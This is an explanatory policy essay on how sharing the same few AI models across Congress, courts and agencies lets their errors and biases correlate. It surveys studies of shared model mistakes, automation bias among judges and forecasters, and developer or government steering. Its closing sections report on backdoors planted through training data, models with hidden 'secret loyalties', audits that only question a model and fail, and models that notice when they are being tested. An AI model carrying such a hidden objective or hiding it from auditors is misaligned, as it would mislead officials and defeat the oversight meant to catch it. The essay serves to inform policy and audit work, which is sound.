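A House aide who uses ChatGPT and a law clerk whose Westlaw tool runs on Claude rely on models from different companies. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, r in the formula for the joint miss rate is near 0, and the clerk has a fair chance of catching what the aide missed. Most measurements of r are well above 0, though researchers disagree about why, and few have tested models on law.

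### Counting shared mistakes

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. To exclude agreement on correct answers, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions both models got wrong and counted how often they picked the same wrong answer.

Two public collections of test results show that AI models often choose the same wrong answer. One, from the website Hugging Face, holds the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The other collection, from a Stanford project called HELM, covers 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. The average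 there was 60%, compared with a third by chance. Every pair of models on Hugging Face shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict, as did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM.

Identical wrong answers matter for checks because they remove the disagreement that Landau valued as a warning. These percentages cover only cases where both models were wrong and, unlike the error correlation r, don't reflect how often that happens. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a home is a workplace, two wrong answers are always the same, so r is more useful. Researchers have now measured it on models from 2026.

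In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers in 400 test cases. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were unrelated. By the earlier formula, two models that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on 4.8% of cases instead of 0.6%. The overlap may be even greater in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 among older models from three companies.

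Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model in a group gets the same question wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%), compared with the roughly 2% expected from the correlations between pairs. This gap grows with the number of models, so it is probably much smaller for three models, one per branch, than for 67.

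### Company, design and ability

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate what makes two models' mistakes alike. On Hugging Face, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs. Sharing an architecture, the basic design of the network, added 7.6 points. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 13.5 points more often.

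*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that the more capable models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by ability and compared each one only with models from other developers in its group.

Knowing which companies made the 2026 models is even less useful to a buyer for predicting whether they will make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was much lower, at 0.07. A weak model can therefore be useful as a second opinion. Even though the small models were wrong about a third of the time, on these figures a leading model and a small one would both be wrong in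 roughly 3.6% of cases, compared with 4.8% for two leading models. The drawback is that the small model would raise many mistaken objections.

Nobody has established why capable models resemble each other. Shared training text is an obvious candidate, since Cohen and colleagues showed that in simpler programs, retraining does little to remove errors that come from gaps in the data. The final stages of training may also contribute, since Goel and colleagues saw a stronger trend in models trained to follow instructions. But when Hossain and colleagues further trained three small models on which answers people prefer, the models' errors became slightly less correlated, so that step alone probably doesn't explain the resemblance.

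Companies may sometimes not disclose a link between their models. On the HELM benchmark, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Buying both models would have given a government little protection against shared mistakes, even though they came from different suppliers.

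Flaws in the tests could exaggerate the trend. If the official answer to a question is wrong, every good model will be marked wrong for giving the correct one, and this will look like a shared mistake. As models make fewer real errors, such questions account for a larger share of their apparent errors. Kim and colleagues also suggest that some wrong answers may be nearly right, so better models are more likely to choose them.

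### One model checking another

A Senate aide might ask Gemini to check a memo that ChatGPT wrote. Kim and colleagues tested a simple version of this by using one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The inflation was often greatest for models from the grader's own company. Graders also underrated more accurate models, because a grader that has a question wrong will mark the right answer as an error. Gemini could therefore approve mistakes it shares with ChatGPT and object to some of the memo's correct statements.

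Goel and colleagues studied the same problem with a measure of similarity they call CAPA. It takes how often two models agree, subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce, and divides the result by the most that could remain:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they would agree 68% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 84% of the time, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. In this simple case, that is also the correlation between their errors. The full measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

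Goel and colleagues then had nine models grade the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Every grader gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate. Keeping a model from grading its own work is therefore not enough to make the grading impartial.

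In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones. The larger models improved most on tasks where the two had made different mistakes before training. This suggests that a weaker advisor can still be useful if it has information the stronger one lacks.

A good checker must be accurate as well as different from the model it checks. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often two open-weight models both accept the same false claim, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share also depends on each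 model's own error rate, and it ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs. An aide who picks a checker from a different company may therefore gain nothing if that checker is less accurate.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without an answer key, which could be useful in law, where there often isn't one. The aide would ask both models about a claim and its opposite in separate questions. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But the test won't catch the error if both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

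### Hard questions and shared misconceptions

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that much of the apparent similarity between models could arise because some questions are harder than others. Students who have never met also tend to fail the same difficult exam questions. Nikhil Garg also worked on the study with Kim, so he is partly challenging his own earlier result.

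They used item response theory, a method from educational and psychological testing. It estimates an ability for each test taker, here a model, and two properties of each question: how easy it is, and how sharply it separates strong test takers from weak ones. The chance of a right answer is

P(right) = Φ(sharpness × ability + easiness),

where Φ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The method assumes that once ability and the question's properties are fixed, the models err independently. Any agreement left over counts as evidence of monoculture.

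Suppose two equally able models answer two questions. One asks what year Congress passed a statute, and each model has a 90% chance of answering correctly. The other asks whether a home is a "workplace" under that statute, and each has a 30% chance. Their average accuracy is 60%, so someone who knew only that average would expect both to be wrong 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. But both are wrong 1% of the time on the easy question and 49% of the time on the hard one, an average of 25%. This looks like an error correlation of about 0.38, even though the models err independently on each question.

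When Jo and colleagues accounted for question difficulty in the analysis of HELM and Hugging Face data, most of the excess agreement between models shrank, and some turned slightly negative. This suggests that many models get the same questions wrong because those questions are hard.

But the method estimates how hard a question is from how the models answer it, so it can miss a mistake that all the models share. If every model had picked up the same false account of the "workplaces" case, they would all fail the second question, and the analysis would label the question hard without detecting the shared error. Jo and colleagues saw signs of this problem when they analyzed OpenAI's models alone. The models' errors appeared unrelated until other companies' models were added to the analysis.

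Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models on HELM are independent or merely too alike for any dependence to show. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that matched their developers more closely than their subject strengths, which Jo and colleagues take as evidence of some real monoculture. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of abilities and questions can explain away any pattern of agreement, so an analyst always has to decide how much of the agreement to explain this way.

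To avoid circularity, researchers can measure a question's difficulty without using the models under test. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each answered by 100 people, and treated a question as hard if people disagreed on it. The errors of nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39, whereas shared difficulty alone would have produced about 0.06. The nine models were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent opinions. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by the failures of weaker models, and adjusting for it hardly changed the correlation between leading models.

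These results suggest that leading models make the same mistakes partly because they share misconceptions, not just because some questions are hard. But the results are not conclusive, since the questions people disagree on may not be the ones that are hard for models. Kohli also counted the majority's answer as correct, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

Kohli estimated that panels of people were worth four to six independent opinions, about twice as many as the models. Few studies directly compare the errors people share with the errors AI models share, but the people in this one were not lawyers and lacked the common training that lawyers have.

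For government, the dispute affects the choice of remedy more than the danger. If the committee and the court both fail on a hard question, the unlawful rule survives, whatever the cause. If they both used a single model with a 30% chance of getting the "workplaces" question right, they would both be wrong 70% of the time, compared with 49% for two different models. On a harder question, which each model gets wrong 95% of the time, two different models would still both be wrong about 90% of the time. Changing suppliers would help little on such a question, and the branches would need a better model or a lawyer with time to read the cases. If the models instead fail because many of them have learned the same false account, an advisor that learned from other sources could correct it.

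### Tests on legal questions

The closest replication in law is *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The models had no access to the internet or to legal documents. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. This appears to be an average over questions, so it is not directly comparable with the 60% on HELM, but both figures suggest that models tend to make the same mistakes.

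Models of similar ability gave similar answers, even when different companies had made them. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more like Gemini 3.1 Pro's than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. A majority vote of all 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Administrative law, which governs what agencies may do, was one of the two areas where the models did worst.

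Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. All 15 models missed only five questions, and Manrique and colleagues attribute most of those misses to the question itself, such as ambiguous wording or a missing document. A committee that consulted several models would still have difficulty knowing which one to believe.

A test on American law was more encouraging, because when one model made a mistake, another usually got the answer right. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models the full text of recent opinions from New York's highest court and asked whether each opinion supported a particular claim about it. The best model was right 97% of the time. Three or more models got 8.54% of the 3,396 claims wrong, but all seven got only about eight claims (0.24%) wrong.

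The two tests differ in many ways, but much of the contrast may come from whether the models had the source to read. Models in the New York test were given the source, while those in the Colombian test had to rely on what they had learned in training, where a gap or a false account could affect them all. If that is the reason, the aide and the clerk would gain most from having different models when each model reads the actual "workplaces" opinion, and least when both models answer from memory.

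Reviewing a regulation is harder than either task because the reviewer has to notice which question to ask, find the relevant section of the statute and explain how it applies, with no list of options. Multiple-choice tests may understate how often models all fail at this kind of work, since with only a few options, some model in a large group will probably guess the right one. When Chen rewrote multiple-choice science questions so that models had to produce their own answers, every model failed on the same 12.7% of them.

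None of these studies compared what models from different companies missed when reviewing the same regulation. Manrique and colleagues collected written answers from all 15 models to 737 further questions, and no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 on their main measure of correctness. They measured shared mistakes only on the multiple-choice part, so it is still unknown whether the models made the same mistakes in their written answers.

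## Do officials adopt what an AI tells them?

How much harm a shared wrong answer does depends on how often the branches adopt it. There seems to be no published figure for the most relevant case, a government lawyer who asks a model what a statute means. The closest evidence comes from members of the public working with slanted models, judges using risk scores or a chatbot, and expert forecasters.

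### Writing with a slanted assistant

Officials use AI for a lot of drafting, and drafting with a model can change what people think as well as what they write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). A third wrote alone. The rest saw suggested text from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. Whichever side that was, people who saw the suggestions were about twice as likely to argue for it as those writing alone.

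Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant. Those who spent four to six minutes on the task moved about half as far toward the assistant's side as those who rushed. In a survey afterward, 45% of people who had used the favorable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Few participants noticed the slant, and even among those whose own view the assistant contradicted, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

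*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two further experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers, with newer models and a combined 2,582 people. In the first, people wrote about standardized testing while GPT-3.5 suggested arguments in its favor. On a five-point scale, their views ended up almost half a point closer to the suggested position than those of people who wrote alone. Views also shifted among the approximately 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Another group read the same arguments as a list before writing, and their views shifted less. If this holds for legal work, a clerk who drafts alongside an assistant may adopt more of the position it suggests than one who reads its memo and then writes separately.

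The second experiment tested warnings. The researchers recorded people's opinions on topics such as the death penalty and fracking, then some weeks later had them write with a slanted GPT-4. They warned some participants about the assistant's bias beforehand and others right afterward. Neither warning reduced the shift in opinion. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

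This result is discouraging because much of the guidance officials get about AI consists of warnings. But the researchers had made the models strongly one-sided. They also measured opinions soon after the writing, and nobody yet knows how long such a shift lasts.

### Rivals who move the same way

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that people mostly did not resist a chatbot's advice when it went against their politics, so rivalry between the branches may not protect them from the influence of a shared advisor. In the experiment, 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats each acted as a mayor dividing leftover money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They proposed a split, discussed it with a chatbot and then made a final decision. The chatbot was GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or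 neutral.

Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. A Democrat and a Republican who consulted the same slanted model would therefore have tended to move the same way, even though one of them started out opposed to the model's slant.

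In a second task, participants learned about unfamiliar topics such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law. On topics that liberals usually support, even the neutral version moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction, which the researchers had not expected. A committee and an agency could likewise shift in the same direction on a technical question where neither began with a firm view, even if no one had slanted the model on purpose.

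Just over half of the people who used a slanted version recognized that it was biased, but they were swayed about as much as those who did not. People who said they knew more about AI than most were somewhat less affected, but only in some of the tests. Fisher and colleagues treat both results as tentative because they had small groups and could not assign knowledge at random.

The slanted versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one. They differed mainly in the considerations they raised, with the conservative version focusing more on citizens' safety and the liberal one more on fairness. This kind of slant is hard to catch by checking facts, since every sentence may be true. If an assistant always discussed the home-office rule in terms of cost and never in terms of the agency's authority, its users might not notice anything wrong.

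### Wrong answers and people who know the work

A half-point shift in opinion does not measure how often people accept a definite mistake. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes two forms in older research on aviation and similar work: users act on a system's incorrect advice, and they overlook problems that the system fails to flag. An aide would show the second form by assuming that the word "workplaces" raises no difficulty because a memo doesn't mention it.

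*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* provides an unusually direct measure of how often people adopt an AI's answer. People judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI system that the researchers had made biased, and could change their own. They changed it in 32.7% of the trials in which the system disagreed with them. If two branches adopted a shared advisor's answers at that rate, the correlation between their errors would be about 0.11. If each branch missed 20% of unlawful rules, both would then miss 5.7% of them, compared with 4% if their errors were independent.

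Judging faces is very different from reading a statute, and people who know a subject seem to follow bad advice less often. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on identification tasks in which an AI aid was sometimes wrong. On easy tasks, the cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar pattern across earlier experiments. Nine showed automation bias, and the four that did not all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answer.

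An agency lawyer or a judge's clerk is closer to the experts. But the survey also suggests that harder tasks increase automation bias, and officials may turn to AI mainly when a question is hard. The cadets' 8.3% comes from easy tasks, so the figure could be higher for a long, unfamiliar statute.

### Judges and risk scores

American judges received advice from algorithms, in the form of risk scores, long before chatbots existed. A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime, usually from a few recorded facts such as age and criminal history. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on how judges respond to these scores and conclude that the scores have had modest effects at most.

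The strongest evidence is a randomized trial of 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges saw the score and its recommendation in only some cases. When they saw the recommendation, they followed it 70% of the time, but they made about as many errors as they did without it.

The 70% agreement rate can overstate uptake, because a judge may have reached the same decision without seeing the score. If judges who never saw the score would have agreed with it 60% of the time, an uptake of only 25% would produce 70% agreement.

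In Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a score that recommends alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. Judges often departed from the score, and its influence appeared to decline over time. They sentenced Black defendants more harshly than it recommended, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think may reflect bias. In another study they review, some of the 62 judges did better than the algorithm, partly by considering aggravating circumstances. Others did worse, for instance by jailing people because they had an out-of-state address. Judges who ignore a shared advisor therefore keep their independence but may make poor decisions.

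Officials are probably more likely to adopt a drafted argument than a score. A judge who disagrees with a score can ignore it, and has an obvious reason to do so when he or she has information about the defendant that the software lacks. A model that writes a memo on the home-office rule works from much the same statute and cases as the clerk, gives reasons, and saves hours of writing. A clerk who rejects the memo has to write another one. But a memo is easier to check than a score, because the clerk can read the cases it cites, while nobody can look up whether a jailed defendant would have fled if released.

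Judges may resist scores but still follow other advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study of judges who claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

### A chatbot for Pakistan's judges

The largest trial of a chatbot with working judges took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026) enrolled 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total, and gave 1,377 of them an assistant called JudgeGPT. It combined OpenAI's GPT-4 models with a library of about 129,000 court opinions and statutes. Every judge with access used the same deployment and could not see or edit its system prompt.

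Judges with access to JudgeGPT used it much more if they had also been trained to use it. The 180 who took only a general course on law and technology sent about 25 prompts each, while the 1,197 who also learned how to use JudgeGPT in their work sent about 212. Nearly 60% of all prompts asked for information about law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided what the text should do and wanted help writing it. In another fifth, judges left more of the substance to JudgeGPT, asking it to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an opinion with little input from them.

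Opinions by judges with access contained more text that a detection program classified as AI-generated, although the estimate for the specially trained group was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Courts with more trained judges resolved more cases, and the share of cases appealed did not rise. That is reassuring about obvious mistakes but less informative about subtle ones, because an appeal usually depends on a party's lawyer noticing that something is wrong.

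The special training also led judges to use JudgeGPT more for improving and summarizing text, and less for answering open-ended legal questions, which the course had described as risky. Six 90-minute lectures with practical assignments may therefore change how people use AI in ways that a one-line warning does not. But Mehmood and colleagues did not test how judges responded to wrong answers, so their trial cannot show how often a judge would have adopted one.

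### Forecasters after ChatGPT

If people adopt what models tell them, their errors should start to resemble the models' errors once chatbots are widely available. Theodor Spiro looked for this resemblance in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, using Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events.

In the first of Spiro's three studies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. Spiro calculated each model's error by subtracting the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the model's probability. The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, and at about 0.75 and 0.74 for the other two pairs. The average correlation was 0.77, and it barely changed when Spiro removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the earlier formula, the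 three models count as about 1.2 independent opinions.

Spiro contrasts this 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research on other questions. Part of the 0.77 also comes from how Spiro measured error. Two forecasters who say 50% every time will have perfectly correlated errors, because both forecasts miss each outcome by the same amount. The gap between models and people may be real, but a fair comparison would measure both on the same questions.

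The second study asked whether the models had influenced people. Spiro found 179 questions that were open both before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. For each one, he compared the last group forecast before November 1 with the first one after February 1, 2023. The forecasts had moved in the models' direction, with a correlation of 0.20. But people also learn from the news, and if the models are often right, anyone who moves toward the truth will appear to be moving toward the models. Spiro used a regression to separate the two influences:

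change in forecast = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + β₂ × (models' forecast − earlier forecast).

Spiro estimated β₁, which measures movement toward the truth, at 0.061, and β₂, which measures any additional pull toward the models, at 0.023. Suppose the group put an event at 40%, the models put it at 60%, and it then happened. The group's estimate would rise by about 3.7 points because the truth was 60 points away, and by less than half a point more because the models were 20 points away. The estimated pull toward the models was not statistically significant (p = 0.36), so chance could easily have produced it.

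The models may have had an influence despite this result. The study had a statistical power of about 23%, so it would miss a real effect of the estimated size roughly three times out of four. In the example, the data are compatible with anything from a slight shift away from the models to a shift of about 1.5 points toward them.

The timing also made an effect hard to find. The later forecasts may have been made only two months after ChatGPT appeared, when few people had much experience with it. Spiro collected the models' forecasts in 2025, using newer models than anyone could have consulted in early 2023.

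Metaculus users are also a hard test of whether people defer to AI. They had less reason than most people to do so, since their group forecasts were much more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best model. They also regularly learn whether they were right, which committee aides rarely do. The site reports a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, and that median would hardly change if a minority of users copied a chatbot.

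Spiro's third study compared people's errors with the models' errors across five subject areas, such as technology and economics. The correlation between them fell from 0.87 before ChatGPT's launch to −0.28 afterward, though it should have risen if people had been copying the models. On technology questions, for example, both people and models had overestimated the chance of an event by about 25 percentage points, but after the launch people underestimated it by 8. With five subject areas and only 60 questions from after the launch, the fall could easily be due to chance.

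The earlier resemblance is more interesting, though it too rests on only five points. Spiro suggests that the models learned people's existing biases from what people had written. A shared advisor might then introduce few new mistakes but make old ones harder to correct. In the faces experiment, people almost never revised an answer that the AI system had agreed with. If a clerk already misreads "workplaces" and the model confirms the misreading, an experiment that counts changed answers would record no uptake, because the clerk's answer stays the same. A colleague who read the word differently might have made the clerk look again.

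### Advice that arrives through staff

A judge or senator who never uses a chatbot may still depend on one through their staff. A clerk or aide usually reads the material first and writes a summary, which largely determines what the official sees. Even an official who reads the summary critically cannot weigh an argument it leaves out. In the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, more judges believed that others in their chambers used AI for legal research than used it for this themselves.

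Cautious officials can also adopt an AI's answers more often than they appear to, because their staff use it. Suppose a judge who is skeptical of AI would adopt a model's answer 10% of the time when consulting it directly, but trusts a clerk enough to accept the clerk's view 80% of the time. If the clerk adopts the model's answer 30% of the time, that answer reaches the judge's decision in 24% of cases.

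AI summaries do not necessarily make legal work worse. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave 206 law students legal complaints, some with AI-generated summaries and some with AI-generated highlighting. The summaries made no difference to the students' performance. The highlighting cut their working time by 30% without lowering measured quality. Highlighting also keeps the whole document in view, so readers may still notice a passage that the software did not mark.

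Staff also shape the advice by telling the model who it is for. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, found that officials are sometimes advised to include the name of the minister they are briefing in their prompts. In its tests, changing the minister's name sometimes reversed the position that a chatbot presented as "based on the best available evidence". A minister who receives such a briefing would not see the prompt that affected which evidence it includes.

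Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a chatbot's answer has become policy. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* discusses the tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025. Observers worked out the formula behind the rates and found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits. The match suggests that officials may have used a chatbot, but they could have arrived at the formula without one.

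Two court orders from the summer of 2025 are better documented because the judges later explained what had happened. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a lawsuit that investors had brought against a drug company. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi replaced an order that had temporarily blocked parts of a state law against diversity programs in public education. In October, Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges whether AI had been involved. Neals said a law student intern had used ChatGPT for research. Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both said the documents had gone out before their chambers' usual review.

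Lawyers in the two cases caught the errors. The drug company's lawyers wrote to Neals about quotations that did not appear in the cases he had cited and outcomes he had misreported. The Mississippi attorney general's office, which was defending the law, pointed out that Wingate's order named parties who were not in the lawsuit and quoted words that were not in the law. These lawyers had a motive to look for mistakes and could compare the orders with the originals.

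The attorney general's office is part of a state's executive branch, so in Wingate's case one part of government caught a mistake that AI had helped another make. The mistake was easy to prove. If the order had cited only real cases but left out the one that mattered, the state's lawyers would have had to know about that case or find it, and they would have been less likely to if they had started from the same tool's summary of the law.

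Neals responded by banning AI from research and drafting in his chambers. Some other judges prefer rules to a ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas encourages his staff to use AI, but they must clear each new tool with him and check anything it produces in Westlaw or Lexis. This check will expose an invented case, but it is a weaker safeguard if staff use those databases' own AI features, which may run on the same model that wrote the answer.

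Rodriguez has also tried the opposite order. He wrote a 130-page ruling in the traditional way, released it, and only then had an AI tool draft its own version from the public filings. He wanted to find out how much time AI could save, and estimated that it could cut a ten-month ruling to two months. A judge who writes first also has a separate answer to compare with the model's, unlike one who starts from the model's draft.

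## Who could steer, predict or withdraw a shared advisor?

A shared advisor's mistakes could be deliberate. The company that trains a model decides how it answers, and someone with access to the training may be able to give it a goal that its users don't know about. The executive branch can put pressure on AI companies because it buys from them, regulates them and tests their models. In 2026 it tried to stop every agency from using one company's models. An agency that uses the same model as its reviewers can work out their likely objections in advance.

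An accidental error affects the home-office rule only by chance, but someone who controls the advisor can choose which rules it gets wrong.

### Small nudges from a developer

A developer can influence officials without making a model say anything false. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from a technology policy think tank, points out that when an aide asks ChatGPT for policy options, one of them has to come first. When a member of Congress asks what the evidence says, the model selects which facts to mention. In the experiments with slanted writing assistants, choices like these shifted people's views, and few participants noticed. Offices in every branch use the same few models, so a tiny change by one company could affect many decisions.

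Suppose officials write 10,000 memos a year with one model, and a change in how it orders the options alters the recommendation in 1% of them. Those 100 memos would be spread over three branches, and none would look odd to its reader. An office would have to compare about 39,000 answers from before the change with as many from after it to have a good chance of noticing that a recommendation had gone from 50% likely to 51%. A tester could automate the questions, but might need the developer's help to get the old version of the model.

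The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Defense Department, describes how one developer can steer its model. Anthropic trains Claude to follow certain values, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes block requests it considers harmful, and has customers agree to a usage policy. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Once Anthropic found out, it worked with its partners to fix this. Users can see a refusal, but they usually can't see a change in what the model emphasizes.

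A developer probably has less control over the assistant used by national security agencies than over one used by a congressional committee. Anthropic cannot see the Defense Department's prompts, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. Congressional offices, by contrast, mostly use the same commercial products as the public, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

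None of this shows that a company has deliberately slanted a model to influence government. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, describes the nearest thing to a real case. It reports that one widely used model consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, which could happen without anyone intending it. A company would be most tempted to slant a model when it has a stake in the outcome. For example, an agency writing a rule for AI companies, the committee overseeing that agency and the court hearing a challenge to the rule could all be taking advice from a model made by one of those companies.

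### Hidden objectives

In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe three kinds of hidden objective. A model with a systematic ideological bias consistently favors one political outlook. They consider this the least worrying kind because ordinary testing can reveal it. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular word or situation triggers the hidden behavior. A model with a secret loyalty looks for chances to advance someone's interests and needs no trigger.

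A model secretly loyal to someone with a stake in the home-office rule might tell both the committee and the judge's clerk that the rule was lawful, while giving them excellent advice on everything else. If each branch follows the model half the time, as in the earlier example, they would both miss this rule's flaw 36% of the time, compared with 4% if they had judged independently. The problem would barely show up in tests of the model's average accuracy or in the average correlation between the branches' errors.

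To plant a hidden objective in a model, an attacker needs some way to influence its training, and Banerjee and Aarne think the most likely way is through the training data. They name foreign states, company insiders, terrorists and AI agents with goals of their own as possible attackers. Backdoors are already feasible. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which a few hundred documents were enough to plant one in models of several sizes.

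The evidence on secret loyalties is less settled. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the awareness and persistence to scheme on someone's behalf, but expect that this could change soon. The position paper reports that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, because the position paper counts a model as secretly loyal if its answers advance an undisclosed party's interests, even if the model does no scheming.

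Audits have found some planted objectives and missed others. The Foundation for American Innovation describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. The teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only question the model failed. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that direct questioning has had mixed success when auditors have a realistic level of access. Auditors also have to guess whose interests a model might be serving, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Examining a model's internals may be inconclusive too, because loyalty to a person is hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about that person.

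A House committee that wanted to know whether its assistant had a hidden objective could usually only ask it questions, which is the kind of audit that has worked least well.

### The executive as customer, tester and regulator

The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the government using a model also needs watching, though Banerjee and Aarne do not name it among their attackers. The bodies best placed to test leading models, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, all belong to the executive branch. They have good reason to check whether a model secretly favors its developer or a foreign power, but little reason to check whether it favors the President.

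The executive also has many ways to put pressure on a developer. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. The Commerce Department decides on export licenses for the chips that developers need, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission enforce antitrust law, and security reviewers decide which products agencies may buy. A developer that depends on an official's approval might learn to anticipate what the official would like and act before any demand is made. The foundation accepts that any administration should review the models it uses, but objects that the access needed to check a model for hidden loyalties could also help someone shape the model's behavior.

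Biden administration officials pressed social media platforms to remove posts about the pandemic that they considered misinformation. Two lower courts found that this was probably unconstitutional coercion. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs had not shown that they had standing to sue. A committee or an employer who suspected that the executive had influenced a model might face the same obstacle. A developer that resists government pressure can sue on its own behalf, as Anthropic did, but if a developer quietly complies, there may be nobody able to challenge the arrangement.

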